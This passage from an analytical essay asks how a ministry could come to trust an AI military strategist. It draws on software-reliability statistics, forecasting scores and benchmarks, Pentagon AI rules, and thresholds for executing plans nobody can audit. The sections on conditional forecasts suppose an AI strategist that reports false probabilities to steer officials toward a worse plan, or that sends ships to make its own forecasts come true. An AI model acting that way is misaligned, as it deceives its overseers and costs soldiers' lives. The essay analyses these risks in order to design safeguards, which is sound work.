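independent ones. Suppose the contributions that 13,000 strikes made to the war's political aim had a correlation of only 0.01 (an illustrative figure). They would be worth about 99 independent results, and a million strikes would still be worth only about 100. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten. If the strikes all stood or fell with one assumption about the enemy's government, they would count as a single result.

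The American colonel Harry Summers described an exchange in Hanoi in 1975 that makes the same point. He told a North Vietnamese colonel that the Americans had never lost to his side on the battlefield. The colonel replied that this might be so, but it was irrelevant.

The evidence that AI helped American operations in Iran is reasonably good on speed, though it comes largely from officials with an interest in the software's success. The evidence that AI did not help American strategy is much weaker. The published accounts describe AI finding and ranking targets, so the political result, whether good or bad, would not show the quality of any strategic advice it gave. To judge that, researchers would need to know what the command asked the system about war aims, what it answered and whether anyone followed the advice.

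CSET suggests extending such software to ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air missions, which now follows a 72-hour cycle. These would be sensible next steps for an AI planner because both tasks are larger than choosing one target, but staff would still learn within days whether the shells arrived or the aircraft flew as planned.

### What two hundred successes show

Suppose an AI strategist has routed 200 convoys without losing one. The zero-failure bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%, but this applies only to similar convoys, and engineers define "similar" narrowly. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. Their example of one kind of driving is driving on a town street at a junction with traffic lights, by day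 and in dry weather, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. They would separately record driving on the same street in a different speed range.

A convoy arrives within days, but a blockade may take months to work, and the ministry may have replaced the strategist by then. An enemy also has little reason to study one convoy, but it will put its best officers to work on a blockade that could make it lose the war. The enemy might even let small operations succeed to encourage a larger mistake.

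It is also harder to tell whether a large decision has succeeded. Everyone can agree that a convoy has arrived, but a blockade might close the port, make the garrison surrender and still leave the government worse off because it drew in the neighbour's ally. And commanders can turn a convoy back if the route looks dangerous, but they can't undo an attack on a neutral ship.

Officers would probably give the strategist easy convoys first and correct its worst routes before the ships sailed, so they would deserve part of the credit for its 200 successes. Salako and Muhammad describe a related problem with the car. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Officers who rejected a route would likewise have to work out what would have happened if the ships had taken it.

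The record also has to show what kind of failure occurred. A monitor can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should. Salako and Muhammad found that records that combine these two failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A strategist's log would likewise need to record unnecessary delays separately from convoys sent into ambushes.

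More convoys would not show how well the strategist's record with convoys predicts its reliability with blockades. Suppose the ministry is only 50% confident that the strategist is at least as reliable with blockades as with convoys. If its failure rate with convoys is 1.5%, then under the worst-case formula for replaced software, its chance of failing with a blockade is 1 − 0.5 × 0.985, or 51%. After 2,000 safe convoys, the upper bound on its convoy failure rate is 0.15%, but its worst-case chance of failing with a blockade is still 50%.

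Strigini (2025), an expert on software reliability, gives an example with much smaller risks. An assessor is 90% confident in an argument that a system has a 1 in 10 million chance of a mishap per mission. If the argument is wrong, the chance is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10% doubt. Strigini recommends a backup claim that would hold even if the main argument failed. If other facts showed that the risk could not exceed 1 in 10,000, the total would fall to about 1 in 100,000. For a blockade, the ministry might establish that it would keep enough ships out of range to defend its own coast whatever went wrong. That would limit the damage from a bad plan without requiring anyone to understand the plan.

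Higher stakes require more evidence even if the decisions are alike. Suppose a failed convoy kills 10 people and a failed campaign kills 10,000. The bound on the failure rate then has to be a thousand times lower to keep the expected loss the same, and establishing that bound takes about 200,000 successes instead of 200.

### How far safe operation can carry confidence

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a more careful method in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Their starting example is self-driving cars, which can't cover enough distance before launch to prove that they are safer than human drivers. They ask how much further a system can operate with, say, a 95% chance of no mishap, rather than asking for proof of lifetime safety. That distance grows as the system operates safely.

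The assessor first states P, the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it does have them, it fails each task with some unknown probability q. After n tasks without a mishap, the chance of completing m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

The assessor uses the q that makes this lowest. The answer depends on P and on the ratio of m to n, as these figures from Bishop and colleagues show for 95% confidence.

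| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| Just under 95% | 100 |

In one of their examples, a company is 80% confident in its car before testing and will accept a 10% chance of a mishap during testing. It can plan for three times as much driving as it has already completed safely. If it runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third without a mishap, it has completed 13 car-months and can plan for 39 more, or about four months with nine cars.

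The same table justifies much less confidence in an AI strategist. After five victories, a sixth campaign is 0.2 times its past operation, so the ministry could be 95% confident of winning it only with a 50% prior belief that the strategist had no dangerous faults. If that prior belief were 7%, the strategist would need 25 straight victories before the ministry could be 95% confident of the next one.

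Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that complex machine-learning systems are unlikely to be faultless. An assessor can instead claim that such a system's failure rate is below a tiny bound, which is enough for a short period of early operation. After that, developers need further evidence from other kinds of testing.

The method also has strict conditions. The system and the way people use it must stay the same, unless someone can show that a change did no harm. Future tasks must resemble past ones, so driving in summer can't establish safety in winter. Mishaps must be roughly independent of each other, and none can have occurred so far, because a single one destroys the confidence. Bishop and colleagues therefore think the method suits a truck in a mine or a driverless metro train better than a car on public roads, except in the car's early period.

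Their company expands by running more cars on the same kinds of trip. A ministry could use the method to go from ten convoys a month to thirty, but not to go from convoys to a blockade.

### Rules and testing capacity in the United States

The US military sets most of its own rules for AI, whereas civil aviation has a regulator that does not make the aircraft it approves. The best known of the military's rules is Directive 3000.09, a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. According to FAS, it defined such a weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on.

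The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023. The Department of Defense says it requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies. An official told Breaking Defense at the time that the directive bans no particular weapon.

An AI strategist would fall outside that definition if humans issued the orders. This directive would then not require senior review of software that had planned a whole war, though it might require it for a drone that chose its own target. The Pentagon has other rules for testing software, but its main manual doesn't yet cover generative AI.

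The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI rapidly and to make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The Secretary of War had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, and defence and intelligence officials had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

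A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon in a letter about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

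Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon is adopting AI faster than it can test it. A Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that aren't set by law. In May the department raised the number of companies whose AI models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or facilities to evaluate the models. It also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

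They wrongly say that the June memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month and names no office responsible for assurance. The 30-day target comes from the Pentagon's January strategy, and the President did assign the work on testing methods to named officials. But an order to write test methods does not provide people to run the tests, so their main argument still holds.

The same office may also end up responsible for both fielding autonomous systems quickly and testing them, which would give it a reason to prefer tests the systems will pass. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that the office preparing for the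 command is to design a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and that it can already influence testing priorities.

### Authority that grows by habit

In aviation and medicine, someone has to decide to extend a system's or a person's authority. A military staff could hand authority to an AI strategist without anyone deciding to, even while the rule that a human makes the final decision remains in force. Officers might begin by comparing the strategist's plans with their own, stop writing their own after fifty good plans, and read only the summaries after two hundred.

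Medical educators distinguish formal decisions to trust a trainee from the ad hoc ones that a busy supervisor makes on a night shift. A war would produce many ad hoc decisions. If, for illustration, 20 officers had worked around the clock to review 1,000 targets in the first day over Iran, they could have spent 29 minutes on each. At 5,000 a day, a rate that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to a book on Project Maven, they would have less than six minutes. This shows how a rise in speed can reduce human control while the rules stay the same. It doesn't show that anyone was careless in Iran, because staffs may review many targets before a war.

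If officers stopped reading an AI strategist's plans, the approval record wouldn't reveal it, because a perfect record might also mean that the plans were good. Suppose 99% of the plans are sound, and careful officers approve the sound ones and reject the rest. They would approve 200 plans in a row 13% of the time (0.99^200), while officers who had stopped reading would do so every time.

A ministry could make each extension of authority a written decision that names the tasks, the software version and an expiry date. It could also test the officers who review the strategist's plans by planting flawed plans among the real ones, much as airport security software shows X-ray screeners images of bags with fake weapons to see whether they notice. If the officers missed most of the planted flaws, the strategist would in effect already be making the decisions.

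## Can scored forecasts build a record faster?

A ministry may wait years for a campaign to end, but every campaign plan depends on predictions that prove right or wrong much sooner. The blockade plan might assume that the neighbour will move a brigade to the coast within a week, that storms will close the strait for three days in October, and that the neighbour's ally will stay out of the war. Between wars, an AI strategist could make hundreds of similar predictions about foreign exercises, fuel deliveries, elections and other countries' conflicts, each with a probability so that the ministry could score it.

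The probabilities have to be numbers, because a phrase can't be scored if nobody knows which number it stands for. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy read it as favourable, and the invasion failed within days.

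### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. The table reverses the sign of the logarithmic score so lower is better for both scores. The three forecasts are illustrative.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
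|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port closed by day ten | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Neighbour's ally joins the war within a month | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Garrison short of fuel within six weeks | 90% | No | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Average | | | 0.31 | 0.96 |

A forecaster who said 50% every time would average 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic score. The strategist did worse than that, even though it was on the right side of 50% in two cases out of three, because it was so confident in its wrong forecast about the fuel. If it had given that forecast 99%, its Brier score would have risen only to 0.98, while its logarithmic score would have doubled to 4.61. At 100%, the logarithmic score would be infinite. The logarithmic score therefore suits a ministry that fears confident errors above all, but a single mistake can ruin a whole record.

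Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating its true belief. Suppose the strategist believes an event has a 70% chance. If it says 70%, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it exaggerates and says 100%, its expected score is 0.30, which is worse. Under a rule that used the plain difference instead of the square, exaggerating would be better, because the expected penalty would be 0.30 for saying 100% and 0.42 for saying 70%.

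A good score requires both calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Resolution means that the forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

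### What scoring has shown about people

From 2011 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran forecasting tournaments on world politics. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers two years in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. A track record needs that consistency, and nobody has been able to show it for generals. Political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in teams all predicted accuracy. A study cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days ahead.

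Intelligence services can be accurate too. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa over roughly six years. The average Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

The 0.240 is the score for always forecasting the average rate at which the events happened. Resolution lowered it by 0.182, and imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their main fault was underconfidence. When they called something 75% likely, for example, they would usually have scored better by saying 90%.

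*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study of 2,013 forecasts, found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the good scores. Some of the original forecasts do look easy, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. A more serious limit is that Mandel and Barnes could score only 39% of the 3,881 judgements in the Canadian reports. Most of the others were explanations, forecasts that depended on some condition, or statements too vague to check.

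Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias, overconfidence. He collected 63,130 probability judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges, drawn from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. They could tell which statements were more likely than others, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

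A random subset of the officials first spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others.

Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions, mostly about present facts, in one sitting, so he measured their intuitions. The Canadian analysts worked on subjects they knew well, and managers reviewed their forecasts. A vendor could make an AI strategist look better than "national security professionals" by comparing it with officers who had a minute per question. The fair comparison is with the forecasts a staff would use.

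### AI forecasters in 2026

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of questions nobody can answer yet, so the answers can't leak to the models as they can in tests on past events. Language models did worse than superforecasters at first. The best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better).

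In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system came from the company Cassi AI. That system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before.

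On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, though, and its questions cover events no more than four months away.

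Metaculus also compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). On the individual leaderboard, people still took the top four places.

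Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections in *Not So Fast* are reasonable. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 baseline ages, and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

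Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a forum post, reports that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, including the superforecasters, clearly beat the price they were given, after correction for the number of tests. No public market will quote a price on a secret blockade, so a ministry would need to score an AI strategist on questions where the system had no price to copy.

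These comparisons also don't give separate scores for military questions. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench generates some questions from ACLED, a database of political violence, but *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes it for also asking about chess ratings, and a Metaculus series for asking about podcast rankings. Skill in one field may not carry over to another, such as war. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although their methods work well elsewhere.

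### How many forecasts are enough

To compare a strategist with a staff, a ministry would put the same questions to both and subtract one Brier score from the other on each. This removes much of the luck of getting hard or easy questions. Suppose the true difference is 0.02, the size of GPT-4.5's gap, and that the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.15 (an illustrative figure). For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the ministry needs

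n = [(1.96 + 0.842) × 0.15 / 0.02]² ≈ 440 independent questions.

An advantage half as large would take four times as many questions. With 99 questions, as in Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison, the same test would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.04 or more. One Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so it would take nearly nine cups to reach 440 questions. Early rankings are unstable for the same reason. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary board, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that three had dropped below them by April.

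Even so, 440 forecasts are much easier to obtain than 37 campaigns. A strategist could make them in a day, and the ministry would have its answer within three months if it chose questions that settle by then.

The 440 questions must be independent, but questions about the same war are not, because one error can affect many answers. If the strategist wrongly believes that the neighbour's president fears a coup, it may misjudge the ceasefire talks, the prisoner exchange, the date of the withdrawal and the size of the reserve around the capital. If the score differences have an average correlation of 0.05, the formula used earlier for airstrikes shows that 440 questions about one war are equivalent to 440 / (1 + 439 × 0.05), or about 19 independent ones. Adding more questions about that war could never raise this number above 20. Ten questions on each of 64 unrelated crises would be equivalent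 to about 440 independent questions.

Astral Codex Ten describes the same problem in forecasts of AI progress. Because AI capabilities are correlated, the many underestimates since 2022 may be one large mistake. A forecaster's defenders can reasonably use this argument to excuse a run of failures, but it applies equally to a run of successes.

Easy questions can hide the skill a ministry cares about. Suppose war breaks out in a region once in 200 months. A system that forecasts a 0.5% chance every month gets an average Brier score of 0.005, which looks excellent. A second system gives the same forecasts except in the month before the war, when it forecasts 50%. That warning is valuable, but it improves the average score by less than 0.004. The ministry should therefore choose a set of hard questions before the results arrive and report the scores for those separately.

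### Forecasts about the options nobody chose

The predictions that matter most to a plan are conditional, such as "If we blockade the port, the neighbour will negotiate." If the ministry chooses the landing instead, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Mandel and Barnes left such forecasts, 15% of the judgements, out of their scoring. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AIs had improved since but were still behind the best people.

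Scoring only the chosen option can also reward bad advice. Othman and Sandholm (2010) examined this in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. Suppose the strategist believes that the landing has a 60% chance of success and the blockade 10%, and the ministry always picks the option with the higher forecast. If the strategist reports both honestly, the ministry chooses the landing, and the strategist expects a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead reports 5% for the landing, the ministry chooses the blockade, and the strategist expects 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so the strategist gains by steering the ministry towards an option that will probably fail. Nobody can check the false 5% forecast because the landing never takes place.

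This can happen even if an AI system doesn't want a good score. If developers trained it on its scores, they would be training it to give whatever advice raised those scores.

Othman and Sandholm showed that a different scoring rule can fix this for a single adviser. For example, the ministry could award one point for a success and subtract the Brier score from it. The strategist would then expect 0.36 points (0.60 − 0.24) for an honest report and 0.01 points (0.10 − 0.09) for the false one. But the strategist would have no reason to forecast the rejected option accurately, as long as that forecast stayed lower than the one for the chosen option.

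They also proved that the same problem arises in a decision market, where several forecasters trade on what each option would achieve and the ministry acts on the final prices. Each trader earns money by improving on the previous price. Suppose the market correctly gives the landing a 60% chance of success but gives the blockade only 30%. One trader knows that the blockade's true chance is 50%. If he corrects the price to 50%, the ministry still chooses the landing and he earns nothing. If he pushes it to 61%, the ministry chooses the blockade, which is the worse plan, and pays him because 61% is closer to the truth than 30% was. The same could happen if a ministry ran several AI strategists and rewarded each for improving on the others' forecasts.

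*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives a solution. The decision-maker must give every option some chance of being taken, and divide each score by the probability of taking that option. Suppose the ministry takes the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. The division exactly offsets how rarely an option is taken, so the strategist's expected penalty is the sum of the expected Brier scores for both options, whichever one its forecasts favour. If the strategist is honest, the expected penalty is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If it reports 5% for the landing, the expected penalty rises to 0.63.

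Random choice also removes the bias in records of past wars, where commanders tended to attack when they thought the enemy was weak.

But in this example, one time in ten the ministry would send its forces to carry out a plan with a 10% chance of success instead of one with a 60% chance. On average, this would cut its chance of winning by five percentage points. Few governments could justify that to the soldiers' families. They would also be tempted to ignore the draw when it picked the worse plan, and if forecasters expected that, they would lose their incentive to be honest. Choosing the worse plan less often would save lives, but evidence would take longer to gather. If the ministry chose it 1% of the time, there would be only a 31% chance of choosing it even once in 37 campaigns. Chen and colleagues also proved that lowering the chance of choosing the worse plan raises the maximum the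 ministry might have to pay the forecasters.

Randomising does less harm when the options are about equally good. In the earlier example, the attacker landed a quarter of the time to keep the defender guessing, and both options had the same chance of success. The ministry would therefore have got the random choice it needed for scoring without reducing that chance. It could also randomise convoy routes or moves in wargames, though the results would apply only to convoys and wargames. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying conditional forecasts with the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This is impossible in a war.

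### Checks that need no outcome

A ministry can test some forecasts without learning the result, because probabilities have to fit together. The chance that the port closes by day 20 can't be lower than the chance that it closes by day ten. The chances that the neighbour will and won't negotiate must add up to 100%. The conditional forecasts behind a plan also have to agree with the overall one. Suppose the strategist gives the port an 80% chance of closing, and gives the neighbour a 70% chance of negotiating if the port closes and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of negotiation must then be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%. If the strategist gives 85% when asked for that chance directly, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

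Jeffrey Friedman ran such a check on the officials he studied. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. People apparently find it easier to think of reasons a statement might be true than reasons it might be false. A staff that asks an AI only whether its plan will work may get an answer with the same bias, so it should also ask, in a separate session, whether the plan will fail.

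Correcting an inconsistency can improve forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. If a strategist gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, taking five points off each lowers its total Brier score by 0.005 whichever happens. Mandel and Barnes cite research by Karvetski and colleagues in which such adjustments made real forecasts more accurate.

But a consistent set of forecasts can still be badly wrong. A forecaster who is certain the neighbour will surrender, and adjusts all their other forecasts to match, passes every consistency check. These checks are therefore most useful for finding faults in the conditional forecasts that nobody can score.

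### Predicting a war and planning one

Forecasting differs from planning because a forecaster usually doesn't change the event. Mandel and Barnes compare intelligence analysts with meteorologists and bridge players, whose forecasts are a core product of their expertise. Doctors and lawyers also forecast, but their patients and clients care more about what the doctor or lawyer does afterwards. An AI strategist is more like a doctor. It might correctly predict that a blockade, a landing and an inland advance would all fail, and still not think of a fourth plan.

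The enemy also responds to a plan, but usually not to a forecast. A strategist could become very good at predicting how a foreign army behaves when nobody is attacking it, yet learn little about how that army would react to a surprise attack the strategist had planned. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that the real challenge may be working out how to use accurate forecasts rather than producing them.

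A strategist in command can also make its own forecasts come true. If it gave a 95% chance that the port would close by day ten, it could protect its score by sending every ship there, even if the ships had become more useful elsewhere. The ministry could prevent this by having a different system forecast the results of the plan, and by scoring the strategist only on events it can't influence. The record of forecasting how plans turn out would then belong to a system that doesn't write them.

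Such a record would still help a ministry judge a plan it can't audit, because it shows how far to trust the predictions the plan depends on. Suppose the blockade works only if four things happen, and a forecaster with a long, well-calibrated record gives each an 80% chance. If the four are independent, the plan has at most a 41% chance of success, however convincing it looks. The ministry would know it needed a better plan, but the forecaster's record wouldn't show whether the strategist could produce one.

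## How much evidence would justify executing a plan nobody can audit?

Suppose a ministry has two plans for recovering a province. Its officers wrote the first, a blockade, and understand it. The AI strategist wrote the second, which nobody can audit but which has passed every test the ministry could arrange. The ministry will never have proof that the AI's plan is sound, but the blockade may fail too, so the ministry has to decide how likely the AI's plan must be to work before it is the better choice.

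### The execution threshold

Let p be the probability that the opaque plan is sound. If it is sound, it does better than the best understood plan by an amount G, and if it isn't, it does worse by an amount L. Executing it is better on average only if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

p > L / (G + L).

If the opaque plan would save 1,000 more lives than the blockade when sound and lose 9,000 more when unsound (illustrative figures), the threshold is a 90% probability that the plan is sound. At 80%, it would probably be the better plan, but on average it would result in 1,000 more deaths than the blockade (0.2 × 9,000 − 0.8 × 1,000).

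The formula assumes that ministers can put lives, territory and the risk of a wider war on one scale.

Suppose for simplicity that sound plans win and unsound ones lose, so p is the strategist's chance of winning. With a uniform prior on p, a strategist that has won all n of its campaigns has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of winning the next. Eight wins give exactly 90% and nine give 90.9%, so nine are enough.

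A stricter ministry might want to be 95% confident that the strategist's true win rate is above 90%. Starting from the uniform prior, it would be only 65% confident after nine straight wins (1 − 0.9^10) and would need 28 to reach 95%. The zero-failure bound, which uses no prior, requires 29.

For a single campaign, a government that cares about average results should use the expected loss rate. It may still have reasons to ask for more evidence, such as the risk of several losses in a row, since a state might survive one lost campaign but not three. A strategist known to lose one campaign in 11 has a 1 in 1,331 chance of losing the next three. After nine wins and no losses, starting from a uniform prior, the expected loss rate is also one in 11, but the chance of losing the next three is 1 in 286, because the strategist may be much worse than it looks. This matters less if the government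 would drop the strategist after its first defeat.

The uniform prior is also only a guess. If the ministry started as though it had already seen the strategist fail twice, the strategist would need 27 straight wins to bring its expected win rate above 90%.

Even 95% confidence leaves some doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that such doubt is inevitable and that expert judgement will continue to play a part in safety claims. In the worst case, the remaining 5% is the probability that the strategist always loses. The ministry's chance of winning could then be as low as 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. This is below the threshold, so meeting the standard that sounds stricter doesn't guarantee that the plan is worth executing.

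### Evidence that shares an assumption

No ministry will have 29 campaigns to go on, so it would have to combine several kinds of weaker evidence. Safety engineers do the same to avoid relying on a single kind, as Bloomfield and Littlewood point out in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how much a second line of argument, or leg, adds.

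The claim that a piece of software fails at most once in 1,000 demands could rest on two kinds of evidence: 4,602 tests without a failure, and a formal check that the program meets its specification. The tests don't support the claim if the person or program marking them misses failures, and the formal check doesn't support it if the specification is wrong.

In one example, either leg alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5%, whereas multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. The example is also favourable, because the marking and the specification are wrong together 10% of the time, compared with 17.5% if their errors were independent.

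In another example, the specification has an 80% chance of being right. With the same tests and formal check, the remaining doubt is 0.02% if the marking is always right when the specification is wrong. If the marking is always wrong in that case, the doubt is 9.8%, about 450 times as much.

Supportive evidence can lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright describe an expert who starts 80% confident in a claim. A formal check alone would raise that to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, she is only 96.7% confident, so adding the check to the tests multiplies her doubt by nearly 90.

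This happens because, in the example, fewer than 1% of programs would pass the check against a correct specification, but every program would pass against a wrong one. A pass therefore suggests that the specification is wrong. When it is wrong, the tests are nearly always marked wrongly, so they also lose their value. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of these numbers look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems.

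The same problems could arise with evidence about a campaign. Suppose the simulation, the wargame and the forecasts all rely on the same intelligence assessment, which predicts that the neighbour's president will negotiate once his garrison runs short of food. The ministry starts 50% confident that the opaque plan is sound. Each test passes 90% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones (illustrative figures). One pass raises the ministry's confidence to 75%, and three would raise it to 96% if the tests were independent.

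But suppose an error in the assessment lets 20% of unsound plans through all three tests, while the other unsound plans each have an independent one-in-eight chance of passing each test. Each test still passes 30% of unsound plans, but three passes now raise the ministry's confidence only to 78%, three percentage points higher than after one pass.

A fourth test of the same quality that didn't use the assessment would raise the figure to 92%, past a 90% threshold. For example, former diplomats who knew the president might play his cabinet without seeing the assessment.

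An easy win might also be a warning sign. If the neighbour surrendered on day three of every wargame, officers should suspect the assessment and therefore trust the simulation and the forecasts less.

### Generals have no statistical record either

When Dwight Eisenhower took command of the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, he had never led troops in battle. If armies required 29 victories, or even nine, before giving anyone command, nobody would qualify. Why should an AI strategist have to pass a test that no general has passed?

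Nobody can fully audit a general either. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) begins with Clausewitz's claim that no model can support a commander at all times, because "talent and genius operate outside the rules". Goldfarb and Lindsay are defending human judgement, but the claim also implies that nobody could check a great commander's best decisions against a set of rules.

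This is a good argument against requiring a long list of victories, but it doesn't show that we have as little evidence about a general as about an AI strategist. The general's superiors have watched him for decades and have seen how other officers with similar careers turned out, while no AI strategist has ever run a campaign.

Armies also know how people tend to go wrong. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, overconfidence was common both among national security officials and among the thousands of people who made nearly a million forecasts for the Good Judgment Project. A commander who knows this can discount his staff's certainty. An AI's errors may be stranger, like the one that lost KataGo its games. But testers can give an AI thousands of problems in a week, which they can't do with a general, so they might come to know its faults better than his. They would have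 to repeat the testing for each new version.

A ministry could also test its generals more than it does. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, argue against Betts that researchers can objectively measure "relative foresight", which they consider a critical part of competence in foreign policy. If they are right, a ministry could compare its officers' foresight with the AI's, and the officers might do worse.

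Another reply is that officers share their general's way of thinking. Sherman doubted Grant's plan for Vicksburg, but he knew and trusted Grant, and could guess what Grant would do if the plan went wrong. But people who think alike also miss the same things, as when every player at Newport made the same assumption about Japanese pilots.

Generals are also accountable. Abraham Lincoln replaced several commanders in Virginia before he brought Grant east in 1864. An AI has no career to lose, and an officer who approved its plan might escape blame by saying that the machine had recommended it. But dismissing a general doesn't bring back his army, and fear of dismissal can make generals too cautious. Lincoln's dismissals also gave him commanders who thought differently. A ministry can withdraw an AI too, but a new version may share the old one's faults.

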